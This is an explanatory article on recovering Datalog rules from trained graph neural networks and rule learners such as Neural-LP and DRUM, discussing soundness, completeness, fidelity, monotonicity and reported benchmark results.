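# Recovering logical rules from trained graph neural networks: methods, faithfulness checks and limits

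## Graph networks, logical rules and what it means for a rule to match a model

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input, such as a molecule represented as atoms and bonds or a database represented as entities and relations. It predicts something about the whole graph, one node, or a possible link between two nodes. Rule extraction tries to restate what a trained GNN computes as explicit if-then rules, which a person can read, check and dispute. The network itself makes predictions by multiplying and adding thousands of learned numbers, and someone whose credit application was rejected would learn little about the reason from seeing them.

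Rule extraction from neural networks is older than graph networks. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, dates it to the end of the 1980s, when Gallant published a routine for extracting rules from a simple neural network. Graphs make the task harder because they can have any size and shape. A rule can match a network's output on every graph tested and still differ from it on the next one. Much of the dispute in this field is over whether such mismatches matter.

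### Knowledge graphs and Datalog rules

A knowledge graph is a set of facts about entities. The fact parent(ann, bob) links two entities, and the fact person(ann) gives one entity a type. In the graph, entities are nodes, two-place facts are labelled edges, and one-place facts are labels on nodes. In logic, parent and person are predicates, and ann and bob are constants.

These graphs can be very large. *Rule Learning over Knowledge Graphs* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the size of one 2016 release of DBpedia, a public knowledge graph, as 6 million entities and 9.5 billion facts. The graphs are also missing many facts. Under the open-world assumption, if parent(ann, cal) is absent, it is treated as unknown rather than false. Link prediction is the task of deciding which of the missing links are true. GNNs have become a favoured tool for this task, and *RAW-Explainer* (2025) describes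 them as outperforming both rule-based systems and methods that learn a fixed vector for each entity. That performance is the practical reason for training a network first and looking for rules afterwards.

Datalog is a language of if-then rules for reasoning over such facts. A rule has the form B₁ ∧ … ∧ Bₙ → H, where each part is an atom, meaning a predicate applied to variables, as in parent(x, y). The atoms before the arrow are the body and the atom after it is the head. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs*, illustrate this with three facts: Author(Dostoevsky, Crime and Punishment), Author(Dostoevsky, The Idiot) and Likes(Crime and Punishment), where the last records a user's taste. Their rule is

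Author(x, y₁) ∧ Author(x, y₂) ∧ Likes(y₁) → Recommend(y₂)

When x is Dostoevsky, y₁ is Crime and Punishment and y₂ is The Idiot, every body atom is one of the three facts, so the rule derives Recommend(The Idiot). It also derives Recommend(Crime and Punishment), because y₁ and y₂ can stand for the same book. Adding the inequality y₁ ≠ y₂ to the body excludes that case. Rules also need inequalities to count objects.

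One round of rule application means trying every such replacement once against the input facts and collecting the resulting heads. Suppose the data hold parent(ann, bob) and parent(bob, cal), and the rules are parent(x, y) → ancestor(x, y) and ancestor(x, y) ∧ parent(y, z) → ancestor(x, z). One round yields ancestor(ann, bob) and ancestor(bob, cal). Deriving ancestor(ann, cal) requires adding those results to the data and applying the rules again. Work on GNNs usually compares one run of the network with one round of the rules, so the comparison leaves out true recursion. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* that the networks they study cannot express reachability through paths of arbitrary length.

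### What a graph network computes

A GNN starts with a vector, a list of numbers, at every node and updates all the vectors in steps called layers. Write h(v) for the vector of node v before a layer and h′(v) for the vector after it. In the general form that Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, use, the update is

h′(v) = σ( b + S·h(v) + Σᵣ Nᵣ·agg{ h(u) : v has an r-edge to u } )

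The matrix S holds learned weights for the node's own vector. The braces collect the vectors of the neighbours that v reaches along edges of relation r, keeping duplicates, and agg merges them into a single vector, position by position. Each relation has its own matrix of learned weights, Nᵣ, so a parent edge and an employer edge can have different effects. Σᵣ adds the results over all relations. The bias b is a learned vector that shifts each position by a fixed amount. Finally, the activation function σ acts on every position separately; a common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

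After the last layer, the network compares the value at each position with a threshold t and counts it as a prediction if it is at least t. The threshold is part of the model, and changing it can change which rules match. In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) set the threshold after training by trying 108 values between 0 and 1 and keeping the one with the best accuracy on validation data.

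The aggregation is usually a sum, a maximum or a mean. If three neighbours have the values 1, 1 and 0 in some position, these give 2, 1 and two thirds. With a maximum, the layer can detect that some neighbour has a property but not how many do. A sum preserves the count, and a mean only the proportion. The choice of aggregation limits which logic can describe the network. Morris and Horrocks construct a mean network that labels a node exactly when at least half of its neighbours have a given label. No formula of first-order logic, a language far richer than Datalog, defines that condition.

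A second limit comes from depth. In a network with L layers, a node's output depends only on the part of the graph within L steps. *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Wałęga and Cuenca Grau, 2026) uses a stronger form of this fact: the output stays the same when that part of the graph is unfolded into a tree, with one branch for each path that starts at the node. The tree contains no triangles, so no choice of weights makes a network of this kind compute exactly the rule "x lies on a triangle → P(x)".

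### From facts to vectors and back

Facts must be encoded as vectors before the network runs, and the output vectors must be decoded into facts afterwards. The 2023 paper by Tena Cucala and colleagues calls the most direct scheme the canonical encoding. Each constant becomes a node, each two-place fact becomes an edge whose colour represents the relation, and each one-place predicate gets a fixed position in the nodes' vectors. If person has position 1, ann's vector begins with 1 when person(ann) is in the data and with 0 otherwise. Decoding reverses the scheme, so a 1 in the first position of ann's thresholded output vector becomes the fact person(ann).

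With this encoding a network can label nodes but can never add a link, since the layers change the vectors and leave the edges alone. One remedy is to create nodes for pairs of entities. In the Dostoevsky example, Tena Cucala and colleagues give nodes to Dostoevsky and to each novel, and further nodes to the pairs (Dostoevsky, Crime and Punishment) and (Dostoevsky, The Idiot), each in both orders. A 1 in the third position of a pair's vector stands for the Author relation, so a link is now just another label. Edges of four colours tie the graph together:

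- a pair to its first member
- a pair to its second member
- a pair to its reverse
- two entities that occur together in a fact

The two novels never occur together in a fact, so the pair (Crime and Punishment, The Idiot) has no node, and the network cannot predict any relation between them, even an obvious one such as sameAuthor. One can create nodes for all pairs, but a graph with a thousand entities then needs about a million pair nodes. The 2023 paper attributes any extra power from pair nodes to the encoding, not to the network. It also writes the encoder and decoder as rules, which can be combined with a rule about the inner network's labels to give a rule about the original facts.

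The more popular remedy is a scoring function. *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2017), which introduced the widely used R-GCN model, uses the GNN to compute a vector for each entity. A separate function then takes two of these vectors and a relation and returns a number. In the RESCAL family of scoring functions, this number is h(a)ᵀ Mᵣ h(b), the sum over all positions i and j of entry i in a's vector times entry j in b's vector times a learned weight Mᵣ[i, j]. If the number reaches a threshold, the system predicts r(a, b). It can score any two entities, linked or not. Rule extraction becomes harder, because a rule now has to match the network and the scoring function together. Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025) note in *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* that earlier work with provable guarantees had covered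 only the more restricted pair-node approach.

### Sound, complete and faithful rules

Let M(D) be the facts that a model predicts from a dataset D, counting encoding and decoding as part of the model, and let R(D) be the facts that a rule set R derives from D in one round.

- R is **sound** for the model if R(D) ⊆ M(D) for every dataset D: whatever the rules derive, the model predicts.
- R is **complete** if M(D) ⊆ R(D) for every dataset D: whatever the model predicts, the rules derive.
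- R is **faithful** if it is both, so that R(D) = M(D) for every D.

"Every dataset" means every possible dataset over the same predicates. Terminology varies between papers. The 2023 paper says that a network "captures" a rule where others call the rule "sound", and many authors call rules "faithful" when they only agree with a model on most of a test set.

A very small network is enough to separate these properties. It has one layer, one relation called edge, and sum aggregation. Nodes can have the labels A and B, and the network predicts a label P. For P, a neighbour labelled A has weight 1 and a neighbour labelled B has weight −0.5. The node's own vector has weight zero, the bias is zero, the activation is ReLU and the threshold is 1. Before the activation, the score of a node is

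score(x) = (neighbours labelled A) − 0.5 × (neighbours labelled B)

The rule edge(x, y) ∧ A(y) → P(x) derives P(x) whenever x has a neighbour labelled A. It is complete because neighbours labelled B only lower the score, so a score of 1 requires at least one neighbour labelled A, in which case the rule also derives P(x).

Suppose further that no node in the training graphs has both kinds of neighbour. Nodes with A-neighbours score 1 or more, and both the network and the rule give P(x) for them. All other nodes score zero or less, and neither gives P(x). The rule therefore agrees with the network on all the training data, but it is unsound. A node with one A-neighbour and one B-neighbour scores 0.5, so the rule derives P(x) but the network does not predict it. This counterexample is enough to refute soundness, which no number of agreeing graphs could have proved.

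Making the body longer does not make the rule sound. If the body requires two different A-neighbours, three B-neighbours bring the score back down to 0.5; if it requires n, 2n − 1 B-neighbours do the same. The 2024 paper by Morris and colleagues gives a condition on the weights under which attaching enough extra neighbours always pushes a label's value below the threshold, and proves that no Datalog rule with such a label in its head is sound. P meets this condition, so the small network has no sound Datalog rule for P. The rule "x has an A-neighbour and no B-neighbour → P(x)" would be sound, but it uses negation, which ordinary Datalog rules lack.

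Setting the weight of B to zero makes the score equal to the number of A-neighbours. The score then reaches 1 exactly when there is at least one A-neighbour, so the original rule is faithful. But this repair changes the network, and if B-neighbours really are evidence against P, the repaired network predicts P less well than the original.

### Why monotonicity matters

Because of the weight −0.5, adding facts to the input can remove a prediction. A node with one A-neighbour gets the label P, but loses it if a B-neighbour is added. A model is monotonic if adding facts never removes a prediction. Datalog rules without negation are always monotonic, because a rule body that matched the old facts still matches when new ones are added. No set of such rules can therefore be faithful to a model that is not monotonic.

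Non-negative weights are the usual way to make sum and maximum networks monotonic, so that adding facts never removes a prediction. A new fact can turn a 0 in some vector into a 1 or give a node another neighbour. Without negative weights, neither change can lower a sum or maximum in a later layer, and the activation and threshold preserve the order. Wałęga and Cuenca Grau prove that any network built from non-decreasing aggregation and combination functions has an equivalent with non-negative weights, so the restriction doesn't reduce what these networks can express. It can be a serious limitation, however, when the right answer depends on exceptions.

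With mean aggregation, non-negative weights no longer guarantee monotonicity. If a node's only neighbour has label A, the average is 1, and adding an unlabelled neighbour lowers it to 0.5, below the threshold. Morris and Horrocks still call mean networks with non-negative weights "monotonic", so the term's meaning varies between papers. The scoring function can also make a model non-monotonic. Morris and colleagues (2025) show that TransE, which scores a link by the distance between vectors, is not monotonic for any choice of its parameters, while RESCAL is monotonic if its weights are non-negative.

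### Fidelity

Most work on rule extraction measures agreement instead of proving it. Fidelity is the share of a given sample of inputs on which the rules and the model give the same output. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, a mid-1990s paper by Craven and Shavlik, fitted decision trees to neural networks and defined fidelity as the percentage of test examples on which tree and network agree. In the A-and-B example, if four of the 200 nodes in a test set have one neighbour of each kind, the rule's fidelity is 98% on that test set and 100% on the training graphs.

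Fidelity scores depend on how fidelity is defined. *LogicXGNN* (2025), a method that derives rules for GNN classifiers from decision trees, weights agreement by class and counts an input as a failure when no rule applies to it or when rules for more than one class do. An unweighted count that skipped the ambiguous inputs would give the same rules a higher score. Under any definition, fidelity is measured on a sample, while soundness must hold for all inputs. How well the sample represents other inputs depends on the data and on how the network behaves away from them.

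### Whether the rule matches, whether it is true, whether anyone can read it

These definitions don't require the facts that a rule derives to be true, so a sound rule can be nonsense. Morris and Horrocks trained mean networks with non-negative weights on LUBM, a benchmark about university departments. One of the sound rules they found has an empty body and derives that everything is a publication. They trace it to a quirk of the benchmark, in which publications have no incoming edges. The networks still had a test accuracy of 91.5%. The false rule is useful because it exposes an error that the accuracy figure doesn't show.

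A rule can also be true without matching the model. A parent's parent is by definition a grandparent, but a network trained on family data may not follow this rule on every graph. Wu and colleagues give the example of a rule with a confidence of 0.9: if x was born in y, and y is a region of country z, then x has the nationality of z. That confidence measures how well the rule fits a knowledge graph, not what any network computes. *Pricing Symbolic Rules by What GNNs Leave Unlearned* (2026) builds on this difference by contrasting rule extraction, which reads out what a network has learned, with rule discovery, which looks for useful rules that the network has missed.

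Zhou saw that accuracy and fidelity can conflict. When the network gets a test example wrong, rules that copy the error lose accuracy, and rules that correct it lose fidelity. Zhou concluded that researchers who use a network to get accurate, readable rules should stop measuring fidelity, and that those who want to understand the network should stop measuring accuracy. This advice still seems right, but it is often ignored. The two measures do differ in practice. On a heart-disease dataset, Craven and Shavlik's trees agreed with the networks on 94.1% of test cases, while the trees were right on 81.8% and the networks on 84.5%.

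Readability is the hardest of these properties to measure. Craven and Shavlik acknowledged this and counted nodes and symbols instead. They also capped their trees at 15 internal nodes, although they knew that in some domains only a very large tree would imitate a network closely. A rule that is proved sound can still be long. Morris and Horrocks can produce a sound rule for any single prediction of their networks, but on LUBM the rules from their basic method averaged 25 conditions. A short rule may also be unhelpful, such as "everything is a publication".

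Researchers disagree about which of these properties to give up, and they fall into four groups. Some build differentiable models, such as Neural-LP and DRUM, whose weights are meant to encode rules, and read the rules off after training. Others constrain the network, typically to non-negative weights, so that they can prove that exact rules exist. A third group fits a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate an unmodified network and judges it by fidelity. Recent examples are LogicXGNN and the decision trees that Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) train in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*. A fourth group argues for making predictions with the rules themselves, which leaves no separate model for them to match.

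## The view that rules can be read from the weights of models built to learn them

One way to get rules out of a network is to design it so that its weights stand for rules. *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and Cohen, 2017) does this with a model called Neural-LP, and *DRUM* (Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues, 2019) refines the idea in a model of the same name. Both models predict missing links, and both have a short procedure that turns the trained weights into a list of rules with a confidence for each.

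Neural-LP and DRUM resemble simple GNNs. At each step, every node sums its neighbours' values, weighted by relation, with no bias or activation function. Difficulties in reading rules from these models are therefore likely to appear in sum-based GNNs as well.

Older systems search through candidate rules and score each one with a fixed statistic, such as the share of cases satisfying the rule's body in which the head also holds. Sadeghian and colleagues argued that no fixed statistic suits every use, and that a model should learn the rules and their scores together. They expected the rules to help people find errors and trust the system, and to let experts add knowledge by hand. Rules also apply to entities that were absent during training, which methods that learn one vector per entity cannot handle.

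### Paths as matrix products

Suppose a hospital's records contain four facts: contact(alice, bob), contact(alice, cal), diagnose(bob, flu) and diagnose(cal, flu). Each relation has an adjacency matrix, with one row and one column for every entity and a 1 wherever the relation holds. Multiplying the contact matrix by the diagnose matrix gives, in Alice's row and the flu column,

Σ_c contact(alice, c) × diagnose(c, flu) = 2

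Every contact who has flu adds 1 to the sum, and every other entity adds 0. The entry is positive exactly when the body of the following rule has a match with x = alice and y = flu:

contact(x, z) ∧ diagnose(z, y) → diagnose(x, y)

A rule like this, whose body is a path of relations from x to y, is called a chain rule. Longer chains correspond to longer matrix products.

Yang and colleagues learn which chains matter by giving a weight to each relation at each step, because there are too many chains to give each its own weight. With 237 relations, as in the Freebase benchmark FB15k-237, there are 56,169 chains of length two and over 13 million of length three for each head relation. The method computes a weighted sum of all the adjacency matrices for each step and then multiplies these sums together. Expanding this product gives every chain, weighted by the product of the weights along it.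 The weights at each step, called attention weights, are non-negative and add up to 1. A small recurrent network generates them for each head relation.

On this basis Yang and colleagues treat attention weights as the confidences of rules. Other models of the time used attention as a stand-in for picking a single operation. Neural-LP, in their account, learns a distribution over many rules, so they keep the soft weights when the model makes predictions. One of the rules they read from a model trained on Freebase data is

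nationality(x, z) ∧ contains(z, y) → marriage_location(x, y)

and it has the highest confidence of any rule for its head. As a hint for ranking possible answers, it is sensible. As a strict Datalog rule, it would derive that everyone with a known nationality married in every town of their country.

### DRUM's equation and its extraction step

Neural-LP saves weights by weighting relations at each step instead of whole rules, so it can give a wrong rule the same confidence as correct ones. For example, two correct rules for uncle(x, y) are that x is the brother of y's mother and that x is the husband of y's aunt. If brother and husband each have a weight of 0.5 at the first step, and mother and aunt each have a weight of 0.5 at the second, both rules have a confidence of 0.25. The rule husband(x, z) ∧ mother(z, y) → uncle(x, y), which wrongly labels fathers as uncles, also has a confidence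 of 0.25.

Sadeghian and colleagues prove a general version of this. If such a model learns two rules of maximum length, it also learns a series of rules that leads from one to the other by changing one atom at a time. Each rule in the series has at least as much confidence as the weaker of the two original rules. If the two original rules have length three and share no atoms, the model learns at least two extra rules. On a dataset of family relations, two of Neural-LP's top three rules for son were wrong, including brother(x, y) → son(x, y).

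DRUM's remedy is to add up several such products. Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, describe a version that makes yes-or-no predictions. For a given head relation, the score of a link from s to t is

score(s, t) = vₛᵀ · [ Σᵢ Πⱼ ( Σₖ a(i, j, k) · Mₖ ) ] · vₜ

Mₖ is the adjacency matrix of relation k, and a(i, j, k) is the weight of relation k at step j of sub-model i. The vectors vₛ and vₜ have a 1 in the positions of s and t respectively and 0 elsewhere, so together they select one entry of the matrix in the square brackets. The model predicts the link if the score exceeds a threshold β. With two sub-models, one can represent the brother-mother rule and the other the husband-aunt rule, which removes the mixed rules. Sadeghian and colleagues prove that with enough sub-models, DRUM can represent any set of weighted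 chain rules without adding unrelated rules.

To allow rules shorter than the maximum, DRUM adds an identity relation that links every entity to itself, so a step can stay at the same entity. It also adds the inverse of every relation. Neural-LP has only one sub-model and allows shorter rules through a second set of attention weights, which let each step start from a mixture of all earlier results, so a path can skip steps.

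The extraction step multiplies the weights along a chain, adds the results over the sub-models, and keeps the chain as a rule if the total is greater than a cut-off γ:

confidence = Σᵢ a(i, 1, k₁) × a(i, 2, k₂) × … × a(i, L, k_L)

Here k₁ to k_L are the relations along the chain. Neural-LP has no sum over sub-models, and its product also includes the weights for skipping steps.

The designers offered two kinds of evidence for their approach. Yang and colleagues removed the test entities from the training data of WN18, a benchmark built from the dictionary WordNet. Neural-LP still placed the right answer among its top ten for 94.49% of queries, while TransE, which learns a vector for each entity, almost never did. This experiment tested the network rather than the rules extracted from it. In the *DRUM* experiments, two computer-science students read each system's rules in order of confidence,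 without knowing which system had produced them, and stopped at the first wrong one. They accepted three rules from Neural-LP and ten from DRUM for the relation sister, two and five for father, and six each for uncle. This is evidence that DRUM's top rules are more often true, but not that they match the model, because the students never compared a rule with a prediction.

### Counting matches

Sadeghian and colleagues mention that the matrix product equals the number of paths between two entities. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik (2022), in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, worked out what this means for rules extracted from Neural-LP, and Wang and colleagues did the same for DRUM. Multiplying out DRUM's equation gives

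score(s, t) = Σᵣ weight(r) × (number of matches of r's body with x = s and y = t)

where r ranges over all chain rules for the head relation. To this extent the designers were right: the weights of a trained model do describe a weighted set of chain rules, exactly and on every dataset. But the threshold applies to the total, which grows with every match. A Datalog rule needs one match and gains nothing from a second.

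Wang and colleagues show the consequence with a DRUM model that predicts diagnoses using one sub-model and two steps. The relation contact has weight 1 at the first step, diagnose has weight 1 at the second, and all other weights are 0. The score of diagnose(alice, flu) is then the number of Alice's contacts who have flu. Because the threshold β is 1.5, the model predicts flu for Alice only if at least two of her contacts have it.

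The only rule with a confidence above zero is contact(x, z) ∧ diagnose(z, y) → diagnose(x, y), with 1 × 1 = 1. Setting the extraction cut-off γ to 1.5 leaves the rule set empty, and therefore incomplete, because the model still predicts flu for anyone with two infected contacts. Setting γ to 0.9 keeps the rule, which derives flu for a patient with a single infected contact. That patient scores 1 and the model predicts nothing, so the rule set is unsound. Every other value of γ also makes the rule set either incomplete or unsound.

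Writing the body twice, with z₁ and z₂ in place of z, does not help, because both variables can stand for Bob. No Datalog program works. Suppose a program derives diagnose(alice, flu) when Bob and Cal both have flu, as it must to be complete. If Bob replaces Cal in every fact, all the body atoms that matched before still match, so the program also derives Alice's flu when Bob is her only infected contact, where the model doesn't predict it. A program could mention Cal by name, so the formal proof uses a person whom no rule names. Tena Cucala and colleagues proved in this way that some Neural-LP models have no faithful Datalog program, and Wang and colleagues proved the same for DRUM. The diagnosis model is monotonic, since more facts can only raise the count, so monotonicity alone does not guarantee that a faithful set of Datalog rules exists.

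Soundness alone is easy to guarantee, since both papers prove that the extracted rules are sound whenever γ is at least β. A rule's confidence is then large enough for one match to raise the score over the threshold, and no other term in the sum can be negative. The guarantee fails below β, because the papers construct an example for each kind of model in which every smaller γ allows an unsound rule.

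Anyone who uses Neural-LP to add facts to a knowledge graph needs a cut-off, although its designers evaluated rankings and the threshold is a later addition. Counting matches also affects rankings. A diagnosis with ten matches of a weak rule can outrank one with a single match of a strong rule, and a reader cannot see this from the list of confidences.

### How much the extracted rules leave out

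A theorem about some models does not establish how trained models behave. Wang and colleagues trained DRUM models with three sub-models and two steps on 12 benchmarks drawn from the knowledge graphs Freebase, NELL and WordNet. They set γ equal to β, which gives the largest rule set guaranteed to be sound. The rules derived less than 7% of the model's predictions on every benchmark and at every threshold they tried, from 0.0001 to 0.1. On two of the Freebase benchmarks, the rules derived none of the predictions at thresholds of 0.01 and 0.1.

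Tena Cucala and colleagues had made the same measurement for Neural-LP with three steps. On the Freebase and NELL benchmarks the rules often derived less than 3% of the predictions, and on the WordNet benchmarks typically 5% to 30%. The highest figure was 54%, at the lowest threshold tested, 0.001. At a threshold of 0.5 the rules derived nothing on any benchmark. The two studies used different depths and thresholds, so their figures don't show which model yields the better rules.

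Several things keep these shares low, and only one of them is beyond Datalog:

- **Repeated matches.** Many matches of one rule can add up to a prediction, and Datalog cannot count them.
- **Different rules together.** A symptom and an infected contact may each be too weak alone but sufficient together. A Datalog rule with a longer body can express this, but the extraction step only produces single chains.
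- **Short rules.** In a two-step DRUM model, a rule with one body atom can use the first step or the second. The model adds the two weights, while the extraction step takes the larger. If each is 0.25 and β is 0.4, a single match is enough for a prediction, yet extraction drops the rule.
- **Small products.** In a Neural-LP model with three steps, the confidence of a full-length rule is a product of seven weights. Tena Cucala and colleagues note that these are typically below 0.5, and 0.5⁷ is about 0.008, so the number of rules falls quickly once the cut-off reaches 0.01.

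Lowering γ would bring in more rules and cover more predictions, but the guarantee would be lost. In practice, users choose the cut-off in other ways. The evaluation in *RuDaS* (2019), a collection of synthetic datasets for testing rule learners, accepts Neural-LP rules with a normalised confidence above 0.6, a value found by grid search. Yang and colleagues also reported normalised confidences, dividing each by the largest one for the same head relation. The top rule for each head relation therefore always has a confidence of 1.00, even if its actual weight is far below the model's threshold. A cut-off on that scale may select good rules, but it doesn't guarantee that the model follows them.

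### Rules that count

The most faithful repair is to extend the rule language. In the diagnosis example, one inequality is enough:

contact(x, z₁) ∧ diagnose(z₁, y) ∧ contact(x, z₂) ∧ diagnose(z₂, y) ∧ z₁ ≠ z₂ → diagnose(x, y)

This rule has a match exactly when x has two different contacts with the same illness, so it is faithful to the model. Wang and colleagues call it a multipath rule. The body of a multipath rule contains one or more chains, each repeated a chosen number of times. Each copy has its own middle variables, and inequalities prevent two copies of a chain from matching the same path.

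For each head relation, their algorithm goes through the combinations of chains and numbers of copies. It multiplies each chain's weight by its number of copies, adds up the results, and keeps the combination as a rule if the total is greater than β. A chain of weight w needs at most ⌊β/w⌋ + 1 copies, which is two in the diagnosis example, because the weights of that many copies already add up to more than β and further copies make no difference. The search is therefore finite, and Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting rule set is faithful for every DRUM model.

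The algorithm has finitely many combinations to check, but Wang and colleagues accept that it is impractical for real models. The smallest WordNet benchmark has nine relations, or 18 with their inverses, which gives 342 chains of length one or two. Each chain can be present in or absent from a rule body, so there are at least 2³⁴² combinations for each head relation, a number with over 100 digits. Wang and colleagues also say the rules may be hard to interpret because they have so many body atoms.

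### Rules for one dataset

If the data rarely change, rules that cover a single dataset may be enough. Wang and colleagues' second algorithm takes a model and one dataset D. For each fact that the model predicts on D, it finds all the paths between the two entities, up to the model's maximum length, and counts how often each sequence of relations occurs. It then writes a multipath rule whose body requires those counts, up to the same limits as before. With the four hospital facts, the prediction diagnose(alice, flu) yields exactly the rule with z₁ ≠ z₂.

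The resulting rules are sound on every possible dataset, and on D they derive exactly what the model predicts. This is a much stronger guarantee than high fidelity on D, although the rules may miss predictions on other data.

Extraction took less than three minutes on every benchmark. The slowest was a small NELL dataset in which a few entities have very many links, which produced about 1.5 million paths of up to three steps. However, the guarantee comes with a less compact description of the model. The algorithm writes a rule for each predicted fact, though some of these rules may be the same, and each rule's body lists every kind of path between the two entities, including kinds that contribute almost nothing to the score. Such rules explain individual predictions well but are less useful for understanding what the model has learned in general.

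### Models that cannot count

The remaining option is to change the model. Tena Cucala and colleagues replace the sums in Neural-LP with maxima and call the result max-Neural-LP. In the hospital example, the product of the two matrices is then 1 for Alice and flu, whether she has one infected contact or ten. Each chain rule now applies independently, and a link's score is the highest confidence among the rules that match. The original extraction procedure, with γ equal to β, gives a faithful set of ordinary Datalog rules for any max-Neural-LP model.

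DRUM has more sums to replace, and Wang and colleagues tried two versions. SMDRUM uses maxima inside each sub-model but still adds up the sub-models. MMDRUM uses maxima throughout. A second diagnosis rule of theirs shows the difference:

hasSymptom(x, z₁) ∧ indicativeOf(z₁, y) ∧ contact(x, z₂) ∧ diagnose(z₂, y) → diagnose(x, y)

Suppose one sub-model gives 0.6 for a symptom that indicates the illness, another gives 0.6 for an infected contact, and the threshold is 1. SMDRUM adds the two values to get 1.2, and neither is enough alone, so the rule that predicts the illness from both together is faithful. Ordinary DRUM with the same weights would also predict the illness from two infected contacts and no symptoms. MMDRUM takes the larger of the two values, 0.6, and never predicts the illness. No choice of weights lets MMDRUM require two separate paths at once, so it also can't express simple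 rules such as bornIn(x, y) ∧ livesIn(x, y) → citizenOf(x, y).

In return, MMDRUM's rules are easy to extract. Weights lie between 0 and 1, so the product never increases as a chain gets longer, and the algorithm can abandon a chain as soon as its product falls to the threshold. Extraction took less than ten seconds on every benchmark. SMDRUM also has a faithful rule set in theory, but with three sub-models and three steps, the full extraction had not finished after three hours on the smallest Freebase benchmark. Wang and colleagues therefore ran it for a limited time with an extra filter, so the SMDRUM rules they print are not guaranteed to be complete.

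The table gives F1 scores in per cent from Wang and colleagues' experiments. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted facts that are correct) and recall (the share of correct facts that the model predicts). Each of the first three rows is an average over four benchmarks.

| Data | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM | Neural-LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freebase (FB15k-237) | 54 | 53 | 53 | 51 |
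| NELL (NELL-995) | 74 | 73 | 61 | 58 |
| WordNet (WN18RR) | 67 | 61 | 57 | 23 |
| Family relations | 89 | 90 | 93 | 94 |

How much performance a model loses in exchange for exact rules depends on the data. On Freebase, MMDRUM scored about one point below DRUM. On NELL, nearly all of the loss came from one benchmark, where F1 fell from 85.4 to 31.9, while the other three hardly changed. On WordNet, MMDRUM did worse on all four benchmarks. On the third, 99.4% of the facts DRUM accepted were correct, against 37.0% for MMDRUM. MMDRUM's accuracy there was 39.5% on a test set with equal numbers of true and false facts, which is worse than guessing. On the family data, MMDRUM did better than DRUM. Wang and colleagues thought many of the more complex rules that only SMDRUM found there looked irrelevant, and they suspected overfitting.

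Tena Cucala and colleagues reported that max-Neural-LP performed about as well as Neural-LP, and concluded that faithful rule learning is feasible in practice. DRUM's results on WordNet suggest that this conclusion is too general. Neural-LP was already weak on the WordNet benchmarks in both studies, so it had little accuracy to lose.

The exact rules reveal things about a model that its accuracy does not. One of the highest-scoring rules from MMDRUM on the family data is brother(x, z) ∧ brother(z, y) → brother(x, y). Since x and y can stand for the same person, the rule implies that if two men are brothers, each is also his own brother. Because the rule is sound, the model must make this mistake too. With a rule from ordinary DRUM and a cut-off below β, a reader could not tell whether the error was in the model or only in the rule.

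### Rule learners since 2025

Newer work has mostly tried to learn richer rules, and it offers little proof that the rules match the model. *GLIDR* (Johnson, Kerce and Fekri, 2025) extends the Neural-LP and DRUM approach to rules whose bodies have branches and cycles, such as the rule that combines a symptom with a contact. Its model passes messages between a rule's variables to narrow down which entities each variable can stand for. The model trains in a soft mode, where every atom is a weighted blend of relations. In its hard mode, every weight is 0 or 1, so the weights together specify one rule. Inference in the hard mode is exact for some classes of rules and approximate for others.

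Johnson and colleagues acknowledge the gap more openly than the designers of the earlier models. They write that soft inference is generally not guaranteed to match any particular rule, and that extracting a rule usually lowers performance somewhat, depending on how close the weights have come to 0 or 1. They report that the extracted rules still predict well, which is evidence that the rules are useful, but their stated contributions don't include a soundness or completeness result for rules extracted from a soft model. The richer rules are also slow to apply. On FB15k-237, predicting one end of every test link took about 40 hours on four high-end graphics processors.

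Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Graph-Like Logical Rules for Knowledge Graph Reasoning via Diffusion Models*, train a network to generate rules. Their system, GRiD, starts from a random graph of relations and removes noise step by step until a rule body remains. It then learns by reinforcement, with the quality of the finished rule as the reward. A rule's confidence is calculated from the data as the number of entity pairs for which both body and head hold, divided by the number for which the body holds. If 50 patient-illness pairs satisfy the body of the contact rule and 20 of those patients have the diagnosis, its confidence is 0.4. A patient with two infected contacts counts once, so the confidence has a clear meaning, unlike a product of attention weights.

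The contributions that Cheng and colleagues list do not include a guarantee that the rules agree with a model. Their design needs such a guarantee less, because the network proposes rules instead of predicting links itself. RNNLogic had already moved in that direction by training a rule generator alongside a separate predictor.

Neural-LP and DRUM are still used for comparison. *PEARL* (2026), which presents a new method for link prediction on unseen entities, uses them as its two rule-based baselines and describes both as learning logical rules. That description fits the weighted sums inside the models. But a benchmark score for either model measures the whole sum, and a user who replaced the network with its provably sound rules would lose most of the predictions that produced that score.

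## The view that networks should be constrained until exact rules exist

One can restrict a model before training so that its rules account for all its predictions, instead of recovering a few sound rules from an unrestricted model. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau, Motik, Kostylev, Morris and Horrocks, most of them at the University of Oxford, have developed this approach for GNNs. They keep the weights that multiply the node vectors non-negative, which lets them prove that a finite set of rules derives exactly what the network predicts on every possible graph.

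The approach makes most sense for a model that people will use on data they haven't collected yet. In the 2022 paper that began this work, Tena Cucala and colleagues imagine training a network on examples of credit applications and using it to assess new ones. Rules that matched the network on the old applications might not explain its decisions on new ones. With an exact rule set, every recommendation would follow from facts about the applicant by a rule that someone could read and challenge.

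### Why small tests are enough

With non-negative weights, sum and maximum networks are monotonic, so new facts never remove a prediction. In 2023 Tena Cucala and colleagues also required an activation function that never decreases, is never negative and has no upper limit, and a fixed threshold that turns the final values into predictions. ReLU meets the activation conditions, but the sigmoid, another common choice, doesn't because it never exceeds 1. Biases can still be negative.

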